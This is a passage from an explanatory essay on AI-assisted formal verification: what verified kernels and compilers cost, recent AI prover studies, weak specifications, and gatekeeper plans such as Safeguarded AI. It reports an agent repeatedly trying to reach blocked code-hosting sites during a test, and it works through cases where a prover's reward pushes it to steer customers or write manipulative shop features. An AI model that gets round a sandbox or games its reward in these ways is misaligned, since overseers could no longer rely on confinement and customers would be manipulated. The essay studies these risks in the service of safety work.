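People could instead ask a prover for a method that multiplies two grids of this size in fewer than 100 billion steps of a specified kind. This is also an output-specified task, and success would be far more useful to an engineer than an exponent. Whether the resulting program runs faster on a real chip would still depend on the hardware, such as how quickly it moves numbers in and out of memory.

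One such success could be worth more than all the computing in the second row of the table. A method that saved 1% of $700 billion would save $7 billion a year, about four times the value of that computing. But probably few theorems have large practical value, and each has to be found only once, so they add much more to the value of mathematical AI than to the amount of computing it needs.

A constructive proof can also contain something harmful. Bridson objected to private companies owning fundamental knowledge, but made an exception for a technique that could break the encryption protecting online commerce. If someone asked a prover whether a fast method for breaking that encryption exists, a constructive proof that one exists would contain the method, and the kernel would accept it like any other proof.

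## How much software can be specified and proved correct

Mathematics could probably use only a small share of the computing power that AI companies are buying, so anyone who hopes to keep capable AI on output-specified tasks needs a larger source of demand. Software is the obvious candidate, because businesses depend on it and lose money when it fails. But until recently, proving a program correct cost far more than writing it.

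### What a verified program used to cost

An operating system's kernel (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant) controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and his colleagues in Sydney published a proof that a very small kernel, seL4, meets its specification. seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and the proof was about 200,000 lines long in the proof assistant Isabelle. According to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), building seL4 took about two person-years and verifying it took about twenty. Klein's team had to invent many of its methods, and expected that verifying a similar kernel would take about six person-years.

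In 2009 Xavier Leroy described CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into processor instructions. It comes with a proof that the translated program behaves as the original does. The compiler and proof together took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. About 6,000 of those lines were the compiler and 32,000 were the proof.

### What AI has changed

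The closest work to a repeat of seL4 is *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (September 2026), in which Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Agents running in Anthropic's coding assistant wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of Rocq proof, and the project took 102 days.

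The theorem limits what xv6 can print on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", for example, xv6 may reply only with "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. This must hold for every order in which the processor's cores might interleave their work, and the system must still behave correctly after a power cut. A system that printed nothing would satisfy the theorem, so the researchers also ran xv6 to confirm that it replies. They have not proved that one process can't leak data to another.

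Even if both researchers did nothing else for 102 days, they spent little more than half a person-year. The theorem differs in scope from seL4's, and methods had improved since 2009, but those differences can't fully explain a fall from six or twenty person-years. Rocq checked the proofs, but the researchers had to design the specifications, and their prompts were about three times as long as the text of their paper. Changing a specification was the slowest part of the work. The proof about "echo" kept failing because the specifications of other parts of the system were too weak, and each attempt to strengthen them took about an hour.

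Agents also repaired the proofs whenever the source code changed, a job few people would accept. The proof is about the compiled program, so any change to the source moves instructions around and breaks many steps. Each time, an agent fixed all the proofs within several hours.

Three other studies tested AI on larger numbers of smaller tasks. Most of their theorems have roughly the form

∀x, P(x) → Q(x, C(x)),

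where C is the program, P is a condition on its input and Q is a condition on its result. In one example, P requires that every number in a list appears twice except one, which appears once, and Q requires that the program returns the exception.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, trained a small model to break such a theorem into lemmas. Lean checks that the lemmas imply the theorem, and a testing tool tries random inputs on each lemma and rejects the whole set if any lemma fails. A score then favours sets whose lemmas are simpler than the theorem, as measured by the number of operators. The theorem about the list has 18 operators, and the model can split it into lemmas with 7 and 8. The model then tries to prove the lemmas, using Lean's error messages to revise its attempts.

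Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, used a general model, Claude Fable 5, without further training. Their system, EasyProver, lets the model start copies of itself to work on lemmas, and the hardest proofs used more than 300 of them. It did so well on existing tests that the researchers, several of them at Amazon Web Services (AWS), built a harder one called AEGIS:

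1. An agent writes a solution to a programming puzzle in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors.
2. A tool translates the Rust into Lean, and the system runs both versions on the same inputs to confirm that they agree. Of 2,356 puzzles, 2,045 got this far.
3. A second agent reads the puzzle and the Lean program and writes statements about the program.
4. EasyProver tries to prove or refute each statement, which it can't change.

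Lwin's tests used theorems from existing software projects in Lean, on subjects such as compilers and circuits.

| Study | Tasks | Who wrote the specifications | Proved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 427 short programs from three benchmarks | The benchmarks' creators | 62% | Not reported in comparable form |
| Ganguly and colleagues | 2,000 statements from AEGIS about 1,257 programs | An AI agent | 53% | Up to 30 minutes per statement |
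| Lwin | 100 theorems from 11 Lean projects | The projects' developers | 100%, or 88% with only the standard axioms | $62 in total, with GPT-5.6 Sol |

The 62% is already out of date. Random testing showed that another 47 of the 427 tasks could not be proved, because the program broke its specification on some input. By October EasyProver had proved or refuted every task in two of the three benchmarks. It also settled 597 of 600 tasks in a set drawn from industrial verification, on which specialised provers had managed at most 3%.

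Within the overall 53%, EasyProver proved 84% of the statements about edge cases, such as an empty list, but only 31% of those that set out a full contract for the program. Some of the statements it proved were weak. For example, one program sorts the numbers in the even positions of a list in ascending order and those in the odd positions in descending order, but the theorem was only that the output has the same length as the input.

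Lwin's 62 cents per theorem is the most encouraging figure, but people had already written the programs, definitions and statements, and had published proofs of them. Lwin also ran the Numina-Lean-Agent system on these tasks with internet access blocked. In 26 of the 86 runs Lwin audited, the agent tried to reach public code-hosting sites, 425 times in all. The answers may have been there, although Lwin didn't establish what the agent would have found. The network block kept the agent off these sites, so anyone who hopes to confine an AI with such tasks can't rely on the tasks alone.

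### From puzzles to production code

The AEGIS programs whose proofs Ganguly and colleagues print are 19 to 67 lines long. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines, roughly 6,000 times as many as xv6 and 600,000 times as many as the longest of those programs.

Short programs can still be hard to verify. EasyProver ran out of time on a 66-line merge sort program, though it only had to prove that the program finishes without an error on lists of up to 50,000 numbers, not that the output is sorted. The program runs on a machine with fixed-size numbers, so the proof has to show that the result of every addition in eight loops fits in a memory cell. For example, the program adds a width to a position before checking whether the sum is past the end of the list, so the proof has to show that the sum fits even when it is.

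In several of these cases, the accepted proof was about 20 times as long as the program, close to the ratio of 23 for seL4. For xv6 the ratio was about 240, because the proof deals with individual hardware operations. AI has made proofs much cheaper to write, but not shorter. At the xv6 ratio, a proof about Linux would be nearly ten billion lines long.

*Vero* (2026) gave AI agents 43 software repositories to verify, and the agents ran out of time in 223 of 344 runs. Unfinished runs cost more than finished ones, so much of the money went on repositories that the agents never completed. The weakest models had the lowest cost per specification, about 50 cents, because they proved the easy ones and left the rest. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) is a closer match to real systems, with 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems written in Rust.

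In OSS-Verify, Anthropic and the company Theorem verified software at scale by proving only that it doesn't crash. Many open-source projects already have *fuzz harnesses*, small programs that feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. OSS-Verify automatically turned each harness into a theorem that the compiled program doesn't crash on any input under 64 megabytes, so nobody had to write a specification. Agents proved such theorems for 239 harnesses covering 123 libraries, and found hundreds of bugs in the process. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines.

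Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz harness tests only one way of using a library. In their example, a library reads data in pieces. If the data is 64 bytes long and a program asks for 40 bytes twice, the second request should return only the remaining 24. Because of a bug, it returns 40, so the program reads 16 bytes beyond the end. The harness reads only once, so the theorem about it is true even though the library has the bug. They have released harnesses for 29 libraries that allow every legal sequence of calls. These harnesses are harder to prove things about, and they offer them as open challenges.

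### Which software has a theorem to prove

A program is a good candidate for proof if someone can write a description of what it should do that is much shorter than its code, without asking its users. By this standard, software ranges from code with a complete mathematical description to products that succeed only if people like them.

Cryptographic code is relatively easy to specify because it usually computes a function that mathematicians have already defined. Google's cryptographic library BoringSSL, which its Chrome browser uses, includes arithmetic code that a tool generated together with proofs of correctness. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes a project with the Ethereum Foundation that translates cryptographic libraries from Rust into Lean and tries to prove that they match their mathematical definitions. Axiom, a company that verifies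 cryptographic code and is not the maker of AxiomProver, points to a flaw in Orchard, a system for private payments, that went undetected through four years of testing and audits. Even in cryptography, the running code may not match what was proved. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic partners, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular AI model wrote a particular reply. The team proved its protocol correct in Lean but, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree.

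Compilers also have a short specification, namely that the output must behave like the input. The engine maker MTU has described using the verified C compiler CompCert for the control software of emergency generators in nuclear power stations. But although CompCert has been around for seventeen years, most C programmers use GCC or Clang, which nobody has verified as a whole.

Designers of protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages, can usually state what must never happen, such as two honest machines recording different versions of the same payment. Amazon engineers reported in 2015 that they used a formal language, TLA+, to check the designs of their storage and database services. They mostly had a program search small cases, which finds bugs but doesn't prove that none are left. Asianet Newsable's *Sonic Turns Consensus Into Math Homework* reports that Sonic Labs, a blockchain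 company, went further and proved safety properties of several protocols, which the company says took five people fourteen person-months. The Beneficial AI Foundation plans to verify Signal's messaging protocols next, according to slides by Tegmark.

Smart contracts are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Customers pay most visibly for verification here because the contracts are often short, strangers can attack them at any time, and whoever drains one keeps the money. The community that runs Aave, a lending service, has voted to pay an outside firm for continuous formal verification of its contracts. Blockchains themselves are longer programs. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* claims that verifying critical parts of one called Monad uncovered bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed, along with ways to make Monad faster.

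Chip designers have used formal verification for longer than most programmers have, since they can't send customers a patch for a faulty circuit. In 2009 Intel engineers reported that they had made it the main check on the part of the Core i7 processor that carries out instructions, and had entirely dropped their usual kind of testing for that part.

Replacing old code is a promising case because the old program can serve as the specification. The new program has to give the same result on every input, even where the old one is wrong. Theorem claims in *lf-lean* that AI models translated 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook of formal proofs from Rocq into Lean, with proofs that each translation is faithful. Replacing a bank's old payment system would be far more valuable, but *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience* warns that old languages such as COBOL may lack both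 a precise mathematical definition and the tools for writing proofs about them.

Interfaces and products that users judge are at the other end. A developer can prove that an online shop charges the prices in the basket, less any discount, plus tax, but not that shoppers will understand the checkout page. "Raise this shop's sales" remains an outcome-specified task, although a developer could prove a good deal about the shop's software.

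Some specifications apply to nearly every program, such as the rule that it should never read memory that doesn't belong to it. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a contest to prove such properties of Rust's standard library, which nearly all Rust programs use. The organisers now run thousands of proofs automatically, but they don't expect to verify the whole library soon.

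AI may also make specifications cheaper. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports tests in which an AI system that writes specifications for C programs cost about 62 cents. By comparison, people took five months to specify and verify by hand a program that reads the certificates websites use to identify themselves. The programs may not have been equally difficult, and someone who knows what a program is for still has to read the specification an AI writes for it.

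### Will buyers want proofs?

Optimists expect verification to become routine once proofs are cheap. The consultant John D. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, uses a rule of thumb that formalising a page of an undergraduate textbook took a person forty hours. He assumes that a page of research takes twenty times as long, so formalising OpenAI's 166-page proof by hand would have taken 132,800 hours, compared with the 17 hours OpenAI took. Cook is comparing one person's hours with the elapsed time of an unknown number of agents, so the fall in cost is less certain than the fall in time. He thinks proving that a smart contract limits its owner's losses would be easier than formalising research, and that customers could more easily see what it saved them.

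Anthropic expects better models and reusable proofs to make verifying critical software much cheaper, according to the news site RBC-Ukraine. Investors seem to agree. In 2025 Axiom Math, the company behind AxiomProver, announced that it had raised $64 million, and Harmonic, the company behind Aristotle, announced $120 million, though both were also pitching mathematical AI. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, adds a newer company, &Truth, which hopes to do in hours or days what takes experts years. He also gives the best reason to expect demand to grow: tested software was good enough partly because attackers had limited time, and AI systems can now find and exploit flaws very quickly.

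If the optimists are right, proofs about software could use much more computing than proofs in mathematics. Suppose people wanted one theorem for every 30-line function in ten billion lines of code, about 250 times the size of Linux. At Lwin's 62 cents per theorem, the 333 million theorems would cost about $200 million. At $100 each, which may be closer to the price of a full contract for real code, they would cost $33 billion, or nearly 5% of $700 billion in AI spending. The total is a guess. Unlike a theorem in mathematics, a theorem about a program can need a new proof whenever somebody changes the program, so the cost would recur every year.

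Sceptics expect buyers to keep accepting tested software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience* lists cost as an obstacle, but also the possibility that people won't adopt verified code even when it exists. Cheaper proofs would do little to change that.

Two expensive failures fit the view that sellers buy proofs when they expect to bear the losses themselves, though two cases can't settle the matter. In 1994 a flaw in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor led the company to replace chips, at a cost of $475 million. Intel paid the cost itself and went on to become one of the heaviest industrial users of formal verification. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The insurer Parametrix put the losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. Customers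 bore most of those losses, yet CrowdStrike reported a few months later that it was still keeping about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers.

AI also improves the alternative to proof, which is reviewing code for mistakes. An AI review takes less work than a proof and needs no specification. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 known bugs in open-source software. Given only the source code, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them by reviewing it and 8 by trying to argue informally that it was correct. Newer Claude models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing any code, which may have raised these scores. But in separate tests, the researchers used AI to find new flaws in macOS and the Rust compiler. An Anthropic model working with a security researcher, rather than a proof,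 uncovered the flaw in Orchard.

When the experimenters also told the model which rule the code was supposed to obey, its scores rose from 11 to 20 and from 8 to 21. A company may therefore get much of the benefit of a specification without a proof. It would still have no guarantee that the reviewer had found every bug, which matters most for code that attackers study closely. Proof will most likely become normal for cryptography, blockchains and the small shared libraries that other software depends on, while most business software gets AI reviewers and better tests. Even then, the market for output-specified work would be large, and companies that write down their rules for a reviewer will already have part of what a prover needs.

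## Whether choosing what to prove brings world outcomes back

Before an AI can prove that a program works, somebody has to decide what the program should do. People usually base that decision on what they want to happen in the world. A bank, for example, wants its customers' money to stay in their accounts. The kernel checks a proof without using any information about the world, but the world could still affect the process through the choice of what to prove. Whether it does depends on who chooses the statement and what the chooser is rewarded for.

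### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of numbers, with a proof that it meets the specification "no number in the output is smaller than the one before it". A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order. The proof is trivial, and the kernel correctly accepts it.

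Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't help much, since the program can return a row of zeros. The output has to be a rearrangement of the input, which means that every number appears in it exactly as often as in the input. Here is what four programs do with the list 3, 1, 2:

| Program | Output | In order | Same length | Rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | (nothing) | Yes | No | No |
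| Returns zeros | 0, 0, 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Returns the input | 3, 1, 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sorts | 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The full specification is

∀ xs, Ordered(sort(xs)) and Rearrangement(xs, sort(xs)),

and it determines the output completely. The smallest number has to come first, the next smallest second, and so on, so any two programs that meet it return the same list.

A specification that only requires a program to sort a list doesn't limit how long the program takes. The program could try every rearrangement until it found one in order, which for 20 different numbers could take 2.4 × 10¹⁸ attempts, or about 77 years at a billion a second. Someone who cares about speed can add a limit on the number of comparisons, and a prover can also prove that the program stays within it.

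Finding these gaps requires no knowledge of the world. One test run would expose the empty list, and a careful reader could spot the problem without running anything.

### What "secure" leaves out

"The payment system is secure" is much harder to specify formally. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro claim in *Provably safe systems* that it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. That is true, but a system that meets this specification could still let in a thief with a stolen password, because the password is valid.

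The bank wants money to leave Alice's account only when she wants to make that payment. The program receives only messages and can't observe what she wants, so the bank has her sign each request with a secret key. Signing produces a code that anyone can check but only the key's holder should be able to make. A first specification might be that the program moves money out of an account only after receiving a request signed with that account's key.

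Suppose Alice signs a request to pay Bob £50, and the network delivers it twice. A program that pays Bob £100 meets the specification, because a signed request came before each transfer. The bank has to add a requirement that the program carry out each request at most once. A program that never pays anybody meets both conditions, much as the empty list did, so the bank must also require that valid requests go through.

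These conditions still concern messages rather than what Alice wants. To connect the two, the theorem needs the form

(H and U and A) → S,

where S is the claim that every payment Alice wants happens once and no other payment happens. H, U and A are assumptions about the hardware, the users and the attackers.

| Assumption | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| H: the processor follows its manual, and the disk keeps what the program writes | A faulty chip, or a power cut halfway through a write |
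| H: the computer doesn't leak the key | An attacker who works out the key from the chip's power use |
| U: only Alice has her key | Somebody steals her phone |
| U: Alice signs only payments she wants to make | A caller who claims to be from her bank and persuades her to pay |
| A: attackers can read, delay and copy messages but can't forge a signature | A fast method for breaking the signature scheme |
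| A: attackers can't reach the bank's computers | A bribed employee |

If one of these assumptions is false, the theorem is still true, but it doesn't protect Alice's money. Proof has an advantage over testing here, because a prover can't finish without the assumptions it needs, so the bank has to write down many that might otherwise go unstated. But the kernel can't check whether any of them hold. Some are built into the mathematical description of the computer, where people may not recognize them as assumptions.

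### Where the faults in verified systems lay

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for faults in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers so that the service survives if one crashes. The researchers found 16 faults, none of them in the protocols the servers use to agree with each other. These protocols are very hard to get right, and the researchers confirmed that even mature unverified systems have many bugs in theirs.

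Eleven faults involved the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Chapar's servers assumed a reliable network. When the network delivered a message twice, a server applied an old update on top of a newer one, which is essentially how Bob got £100. Verdi deleted its old copy of the data before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash before then lost both. It also crashed when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function generated from the verified code ran out of memory, a limit the proof didn't cover.

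Three faults were in the verification tools, and two of those could make the tools pass an incorrect program. The remaining two faults were in specifications. IronFleet discards duplicate requests, but its specification doesn't require this. The researchers turned the feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew about the gap and that their definition of correctness didn't cover duplicates. They added a comment to the code saying so. The other specification fault was in Chapar, where a test checked a condition the program had already established, so the test could never fail.

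Three research prototypes are a small sample. IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts and no faults in the connecting layer, which suggests that verifying more of a system helps.

In 2011 another group of researchers reported testing eleven C compilers with randomly generated programs. They found 325 bugs, and even respected commercial compilers produced wrong results. They traced six wrong results in CompCert, the verified compiler, to a part that nobody had verified. In one case, a function returned 0 instead of 1. Two further faults came from an incomplete description of the processor, which omitted that a certain number has to fit in 16 bits. CompCert produced larger numbers, and the next program in the chain rejected them. After about six years of processor time, the researchers had found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle part, though they found bugs in the middle part of every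 other compiler.

| Where the fault lay | Three distributed systems | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| The proved core | 0 | 0 |
| The specification | 2 | 0 |
| Unverified code, or an assumption about the machine | 11 | 8 |
| The verification tools | 3 | 0 |

The CompCert column leaves out a handful of crashes that the researchers didn't explain. Partly because of their reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the compiler. A few years later, a million random programs exposed no errors in CompCert and one in the unverified GCC. The GCC developers quickly fixed it, and another million programs exposed no errors in either compiler. So intensive testing can make ordinary software nearly as reliable as verified software, at least on programs like the ones in the test.

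### Three ways of choosing the statement

CompCert's developer changed what he proved after seeing how the compiler behaved. This might make proving an outcome-specified task, depending on whether we mean the prover's task or the whole process.

| Who chooses the statement | The prover's task | The whole process |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes it once | Output-specified | Output-specified for the AI |
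| People revise it after seeing what the product did | Output-specified, if each proof earns its own separate reward | Outcome-specified |
| An AI writes it, and its reward depends on later effects | Output-specified, if a separate AI does the proving | Outcome-specified |

If a person writes the specification once, the AI's reward doesn't depend on what that person hopes will happen in the world. The proof still counts as a success even if the bank's customers lose money next year.

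If people revise the specification, they stop when they like what the product does, so the process as a whole aims at an outcome. This is how engineers normally work. Each check V(s, p) still ignores the world, but a prover can acquire a reason to influence the world if it gets credit for several rounds together. Its total reward over two rounds is

V(s₁, p₁) + V(s₂, p₂),

where s₂ depends on what happened after people ran the first program. Suppose two programs both meet s₁. One works well, so the bank's next request is ambitious, and the AI has a 50% chance of meeting it. The other annoys customers in some way that s₁ doesn't cover, so the bank asks for a simple repair, which the AI has a 95% chance of proving. Over both rounds, the good program earns 1.5 on average and the annoying one earns 1.95. An AI trained on the total would learn to write the annoying program, even though it earns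 every point from the kernel.

Developers can remove this reward by training the AI on each proof separately and ignoring what people ask for next. The AI might still pick up other aims during training, but its reward wouldn't encourage it to steer its customers.

If an AI writes the specification and is rewarded for the shop's sales, it has the same task as the AI that runs the shop. It might specify that the checkout adds insurance to every basket unless the customer removes it, or that the website shows "only 2 left" beside every product. A second AI, whose task is output-specified, then proves that the program does this for every input, which makes the trick completely reliable. Confining the prover doesn't help much here, because the danger now comes from the AI that writes the specifications. If one model does both jobs, developers have trained the prover to raise sales too.

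### An AI that picks conjectures

The same test works for an AI that chooses mathematical statements for a prover. Researchers have built systems in which a single model both proposes problems and solves them. Suppose such a model earns a point for each conjecture it proves in one to five of ten attempts, so that the conjectures are neither trivial nor hopeless. Anyone with the model and the checker could calculate this score without knowing anything else about the world, so the task is output-specified. The AI might still produce dull conjectures, such as awkward facts about very large numbers.

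Developers could also reward usefulness to other proofs. They could fix a set of theorems and score a new lemma L by

U(L) = (length of their proofs without L) − (length with L) − (length of L's own proof).

If 50 theorems take 10,000 lines to prove without L and 7,000 with it, and L itself takes 500 lines, then U(L) = 10,000 − 7,000 − 500 = 2,500. This score is also output-specified, although people choose the 50 theorems. It would be just as high if all of them were about breaking codes.

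If the reward depends on whether mathematicians find a conjecture interesting, the task becomes outcome-specified. The AI could score well by learning what a few influential people like, or by describing ordinary conjectures as if they were exciting. If a language model rated the conjectures instead, the score would again be a property of the text, but the AI could learn that model's weaknesses.

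### How AI-written specifications get checked

In the AEGIS project of Ganguly and colleagues, the agent that writes specifications produced 11,533 statements. The researchers asked it for some that should be true and others that should be false, such as a claim with a missing condition or a limit that is off by one. They removed duplicates, trivial statements and those whose conditions nothing could meet, then gave the rest to EasyProver to prove or refute.

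If EasyProver proves a statement that the writer meant to be true, or refutes one that the writer meant to be false, the result confirms that the writer understood the program. The opposite result shows a mismatch. Ganguly and colleagues suggest rewarding the writer when the result matches its intention, though they haven't trained a model this way. This reward would depend only on the statement, the stated intention and the kernel, so the AI that writes specifications would have an output-specified task, unlike the AI rewarded for the shop's sales.

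This doesn't ensure that the specification is any good. "The output is in order" is true of every correct sorting program, so it would earn the reward, and an AI trained this way could learn to write true but weak statements. As a better test, Fonseca and colleagues recommend damaging the program on purpose and checking whether it still passes. Deleting the last number from a sorted list leaves the list in order, so that specification misses the fault. Changing 1, 2, 3 to 1, 1, 3 preserves both order and length, so only a requirement that the output be a rearrangement of the input catches the fault. Switching off IronFleet's protection against duplicates was a test of this kind. Ganguly and colleagues can also generate damaged programs automatically by making small edits to correct ones, but they haven't reported how well their specifications detect them.

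Damaged programs reveal what a specification omits about the program, but not that somebody might steal Alice's phone, because no edit to the program makes that more or less likely. To anticipate such a theft, the bank needs experience of real attacks or somebody who can imagine them. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann expects people to rely increasingly on the specifications and assumptions being right as AI takes over the proving. The programme is funding tools that would show reviewers unusual cases and hidden assumptions. The programme also asks whose preferences a specification should reflect when the people affected disagree about acceptable risk, a question no checker can settle.

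### Theorems about a model of the world

Assumptions about hardware and users can grow into a *world model*, a mathematical description of part of the physical or social world. Suppose a program controls a pump that fills a 100-litre tank. It reads a sensor once a second and turns the pump off if the reading is 95 litres or more. Somebody could prove that the program does this without knowing anything about tanks. To prove that the tank never overflows, they also need a model in which, for example, the sensor is accurate, the pump adds at most two litres a second, and the pump stops immediately when turned off. In that model, the level rises by at most two litres between readings, so a tank that starts below 95 litres stays below 97.

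If the real sensor reads ten litres too low, the program will not turn off the pump until the tank has overflowed. The theorem is still true of the model, and V still has the value 1. Proving theorems about a world model is therefore an output-specified task, but the kernel can't check the model against the world, so somebody has to do that.

Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* claims that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". It proposes making machines prove that they obey safety rules before they act. Higher-level rules would govern changes to those rules, and the highest might encode basic human values. AI would find the algorithms, write the programs and prove them correct, while people kept control of the specifications, with AI's help. The plan would start with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

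The authors expect the finished programs to be ordinary code, because neural networks are too messy to verify easily. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which an automated system worked out how a network had learned to add numbers and wrote the method as a Python program. The researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. Addition is a convenient choice because everybody agrees on the right answer. He also proposes making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without at least a numerical bound on its risk.

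Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out a more detailed plan for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. He observes that a specification about an AI's inputs and outputs can't express any physical kind of safety, for the same reason that the first theorem about the pump doesn't mention a flood. The theorem he wanted has roughly the form

for every c in C, P(harm | c, π) ≤ ε,

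where π is the AI that controls the system, C is a set of possible starting conditions, ε is an acceptable risk, and the world model determines the probability P. He planned a "gatekeeper" with three parts:

1. AI systems help experts write a world model and a specification that people can read and audit.
2. AI systems search for a proof that the controller keeps the risk below the limit, and a checker, itself verified, confirms it.
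3. A training process turns a powerful model into a controller that is easier to prove things about.

This partly answers Soares's objection that somebody would still have to describe the world before a prover could help, because AI would do much of the describing. But the result depends on how developers reward the AI that writes the model. If they reward it whenever the gatekeeper approves a controller, it can succeed by leaving sticking valves and faulty sensors out of the model. If they score the model against a fixed file of past measurements, the task is output-specified, although the file may not contain the rare events that matter most. If they score the AI's predictions about the future, and it can also influence the plant, it can score better by making the plant more predictable, which may not be what anyone wants. Dalrymple's safeguard is to have teams of people audit the model.

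### The case against proofs about the world

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an August 2024 essay, argues that proofs of this kind will not protect against the most serious AI threats in the near future. Its first example is the lander that put NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. The verification did not cover whether the lander would survive the atmosphere or whether a transistor would break. By the essay's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

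The essay's other main objections are about the model:

- *Complexity.* To show that a new virus is harmless, a model would have to predict what it does inside a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the limit of the technology simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a body has about 36 trillion cells.
- *Data.* A model also needs to know how things stand at the start. Google's map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would take about a million times as much.
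- *Identity.* Even with a valid proof about a machine that makes DNA, a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one in the proof.
- *Timing.* AI is likely to help much more with proving than with modelling, where decades of expert work have left these problems unsolved.

A commenter objected that the essay attacks an exaggerated version of the proposals, since nobody needs to simulate a body to prove that a machine can't make certain known pathogens. The objection is a good one, because a list of forbidden sequences is much easier to write down than a definition of "harmless". But the list wouldn't include a new virus. People often make a specification provable in this way, by leaving out part of what they wanted because nobody knows how to define it.

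Omohundro replied that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, rather than having to verify existing ones. He argued that physicists already have a complete formal description of the laws behind everyday life, and that each branch of engineering has its own models and safety rules, some of which researchers are translating into Lean. He also reported that several experts expected AI provers to match people with doctorates by 2026, which he thought would make many safety applications possible.

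The forecast about provers was accurate, but it doesn't address the essay's point that modelling is the harder part, and the large verification projects of 2026, such as xv6 and OSS-Verify, were about software. Another participant doubted that the laws of physics help as much as Omohundro suggested. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, fluids and friction, and often rely on measurements because they can't derive the answer from particle behaviour. A model built on measurements can be wrong in situations that nobody has measured.

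Another objection applies even to software. A programmer can prove that a program keeps intruders out of her own computer. But to prove that it harms nobody else's, she would have to describe all the other computers it might contact, including any undiscovered faults in them, because a series of innocent-looking requests might crash somebody's database. When asked to clarify, Omohundro said he was focused on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI and wanted proofs about specified kinds of attacker. Such proofs are much more achievable than a proof that an AI is harmless. He accepted that an AI hiding from the protected systems could be a huge problem.

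### What became of Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple had hoped that the programme would lead countries to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with numerical safety guarantees. He thought they might agree if the work took less than 15 years and such systems could meanwhile provide more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning, and to test the gatekeeper on problems such as balancing electricity grids.

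In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. It let existing projects that control physical systems finish but dropped its next call for them, partly because, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, companies had made high-risk AI openly available, which the plan had assumed might not happen. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely".

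These reasons concern the speed of AI and the behaviour of companies, so the change isn't evidence that world models don't work. It does mean the programme probably won't show whether a gatekeeper could run something like a power grid. The programme has £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. Its first target is now cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. This is close to the essay's view that proofs about the software in such systems are worth having.

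Ammann cites encouraging evidence from an earlier American programme, in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another talk, also favours using AI to write verified software. But he doesn't consider this a substitute for work on AI safety, and he thinks anyone who offered verified software in place of generally capable AI would lose to competitors.

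ARIA still recognises that a theorem can be true without protecting anyone. In a later version of its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA invites teams to build secure software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". The teams work in eight-week stages, and a separate team attacks every system they verify. If the attackers get in through something like Alice's stolen phone, the proof will still be valid, and the builders will know which assumption to change.
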